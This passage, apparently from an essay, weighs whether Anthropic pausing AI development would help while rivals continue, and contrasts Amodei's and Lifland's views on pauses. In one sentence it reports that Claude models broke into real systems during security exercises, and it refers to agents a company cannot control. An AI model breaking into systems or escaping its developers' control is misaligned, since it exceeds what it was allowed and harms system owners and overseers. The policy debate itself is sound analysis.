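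Anthropic's best defence is that a pause by one company may achieve little while its rivals continue. A lone pause delays the frontier by at most the length of the company's lead. If Anthropic led by 12 weeks, a six-week pause would delay the next capability by six weeks, but a 30-week pause would delay it by only 12, because a rival would get there first. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is roughly why version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or its close competitors also have strong safeguards.

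But this calculation covers only the arrival of a capability, and some harm comes from a company's own models. A pause at Anthropic could have prevented Claude models from breaking into real systems, as they did during security exercises, whatever OpenAI was doing. Competition is a better excuse for releasing a model similar to one criminals can already use elsewhere than for running an agent the company can't control.

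It also matters whether rivals would continue. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. A promise to pause if others do could help with such an agreement, but only if each side can check on the others. Under version 3.0, Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.
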